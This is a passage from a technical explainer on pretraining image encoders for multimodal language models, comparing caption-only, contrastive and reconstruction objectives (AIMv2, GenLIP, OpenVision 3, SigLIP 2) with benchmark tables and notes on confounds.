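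The pixel loss may matter more at larger scale. With a larger encoder, Fini and colleagues saw the caption-only model begin to level off as they added data, while AIMv2 kept improving. The released AIMv2 models were trained on 12 billion examples, about a third of them with machine-written captions, so differences in training data also contribute to their lead over the released CLIP and SigLIP models.

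Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVision 3*, added reconstruction for a different purpose. They wanted one set of region vectors to serve both for understanding images and for generating them. Their encoder processes the output of a frozen image compressor, and its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cap}} + L_{\text{con}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{rec}}$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how well a decoder can rebuild the picture. Adding this term made no visible difference to the captioning and contrastive losses. A version trained on reconstruction alone hardly improved at matching images with captions. In LLaVA-1.5, OpenVision 3 performed about as well as OpenAI's CLIP, leading on some benchmarks and trailing on others. But that CLIP dates from 2021 and learned from different data, so the result says little about what reconstruction adds to understanding.

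### GenLIP: no decoder

In GenLIP, the encoder from *Let ViT Speak*, one Transformer processes the image patches and then the caption. Each patch can use information from all the other patches, while each word can use only the image and the preceding words. After pretraining, the researchers discard the parts that handle words and keep the rest as the image encoder.

At first this design damaged the features. A few region vectors came to summarize the whole image, and the model predicted the words mostly from those, so the other vectors held less detail. The researchers then added a learned gate that scales the output of each attention head. With an attention probe on ImageNet, an encoder with 400 million weights scored 76.2% without the gates and 84.3% with them.

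GenLIP first trained on 8 billion examples, in eight passes through a billion 224-pixel-wide web images with machine-written captions. It then trained for one pass on 39 million images with long captions, keeping each image's aspect ratio and using up to 1,024 patches per image. SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion examples. The table shows scores with frozen encoders and a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

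| Encoder size | Test | SigLIP 2 | GenLIP, first stage | GenLIP, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (300 million weights) | average of 14 | 58.7 | 55.2 | 61.5 |
| | reading text (OCRBench) | 45.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 |
| 400 million weights | average of 14 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| | reading text (OCRBench) | 47.2 | 39.2 | 51.5 |
| ViT-g (1.1 billion weights) | average of 14 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
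| | reading text (OCRBench) | 47.3 | 42.5 | 55.6 |

After the first stage, GenLIP was still behind SigLIP 2 at every size. It took the lead only after the short second stage, with its largest gains on text. The claim that 8 billion examples can match 40 billion therefore depends on the second stage's 39 million images, which were larger and had much longer captions. It is unclear which change helped more, because both happened at once.

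In a better-matched test, SigLIP, OpenVision 2 and GenLIP each trained on the same 2 billion examples and averaged 54.4, 55.9 and 57.2, respectively. SigLIP and OpenVision 2 also had a short extra training stage with larger images, which may be why GenLIP trailed OpenVision 2 by 6.3 points on OCRBench despite its higher average. All three learned from long machine-written captions. Contrastive models such as SigLIP make little use of these captions beyond the opening summary, so SigLIP would probably have trailed by less if all three had trained on ordinary web text.

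The researchers also tested whether the Transformer should begin as a trained language model. It averaged 54.8 when it started from the weights of Qwen3, a language model with 600 million weights, and 56.0 when it started from random weights. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which a pretrained T5 decoder brought no benefit. *Let ViT Speak* suggests that a pretrained language model relies on shortcuts in the text and learns less about the image.

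### What caption-only encoders give up

To search a million photos, a contrastive model encodes each photo once and stores the vectors. Each query, such as "a dog on a beach", then takes one pass through the text encoder and a million dot products. A caption-only model would have to compute the probability of the query text separately for every photo, just as it computes a separate probability for every class name in zero-shot classification.

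As with CapPa, training a text encoder afterwards restores these abilities but takes extra compute. Fini and colleagues froze AIMv2 and trained a text encoder to match it on 3 billion image-text pairs. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet reached 77.0%, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP and 80.4% for SigLIP, which was trained on 40 billion pairs. A caption-only encoder trained on 2 billion pairs reached 75.0% with the same method.

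GenLIP's features are also weaker for classification. With an attention probe, the version with 400 million weights scored 83.1% on ImageNet after both stages, while SigLIP scored 86.7% and SigLIP 2 scored 88.9%. The second stage, which greatly improved text reading, lowered the ImageNet score at all three model sizes.

Developers who want both abilities need not pay much for them if the two losses share a decoder, as in CoCa.

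### Training the encoder with the language model

An encoder can also start from random weights and train together with the language model, without separate pretraining. It then learns by captioning, since the language model predicts words from the region vectors and training uses its errors to update the encoder. Brown and colleagues found such an encoder about as good as pretrained ones for the same total compute. Spending 60% of the compute on pretraining the encoder clearly lowered the scores on both images and text.

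Most developers start from a finished language model and a freely available encoder, so Brown and colleagues also tested adding images to a language model already trained on a trillion tokens of text. Even without counting its pretraining, a contrastive encoder did worse than one trained from scratch, mainly on text, charts and vision-centric questions. They suggest that contrastive features lack fine detail, and that a language model that has learned to rely on text is slow to correct them. However, the contrastive encoder was pretrained on web alt-text, while the joint training used machine-written captions. They did not repeat this test with an encoder pretrained by captioning.

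Removing the encoder and feeding image patches directly into a language model of 1.7 billion weights lowered the average score on questions about images from 44.4 to 39.0. Enlarging the language model by as many weights as the encoder had did not help. Reserving those added weights for image vectors in the model's first eight layers raised the score to 45.0, so the model needs weights dedicated to images, though not necessarily in a separate network.

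Some recent models have an image encoder and others do not. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, has one that was trained from scratch with the language model. Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model without an encoder, but the later Inkling 2 Small has one with 292 million weights.
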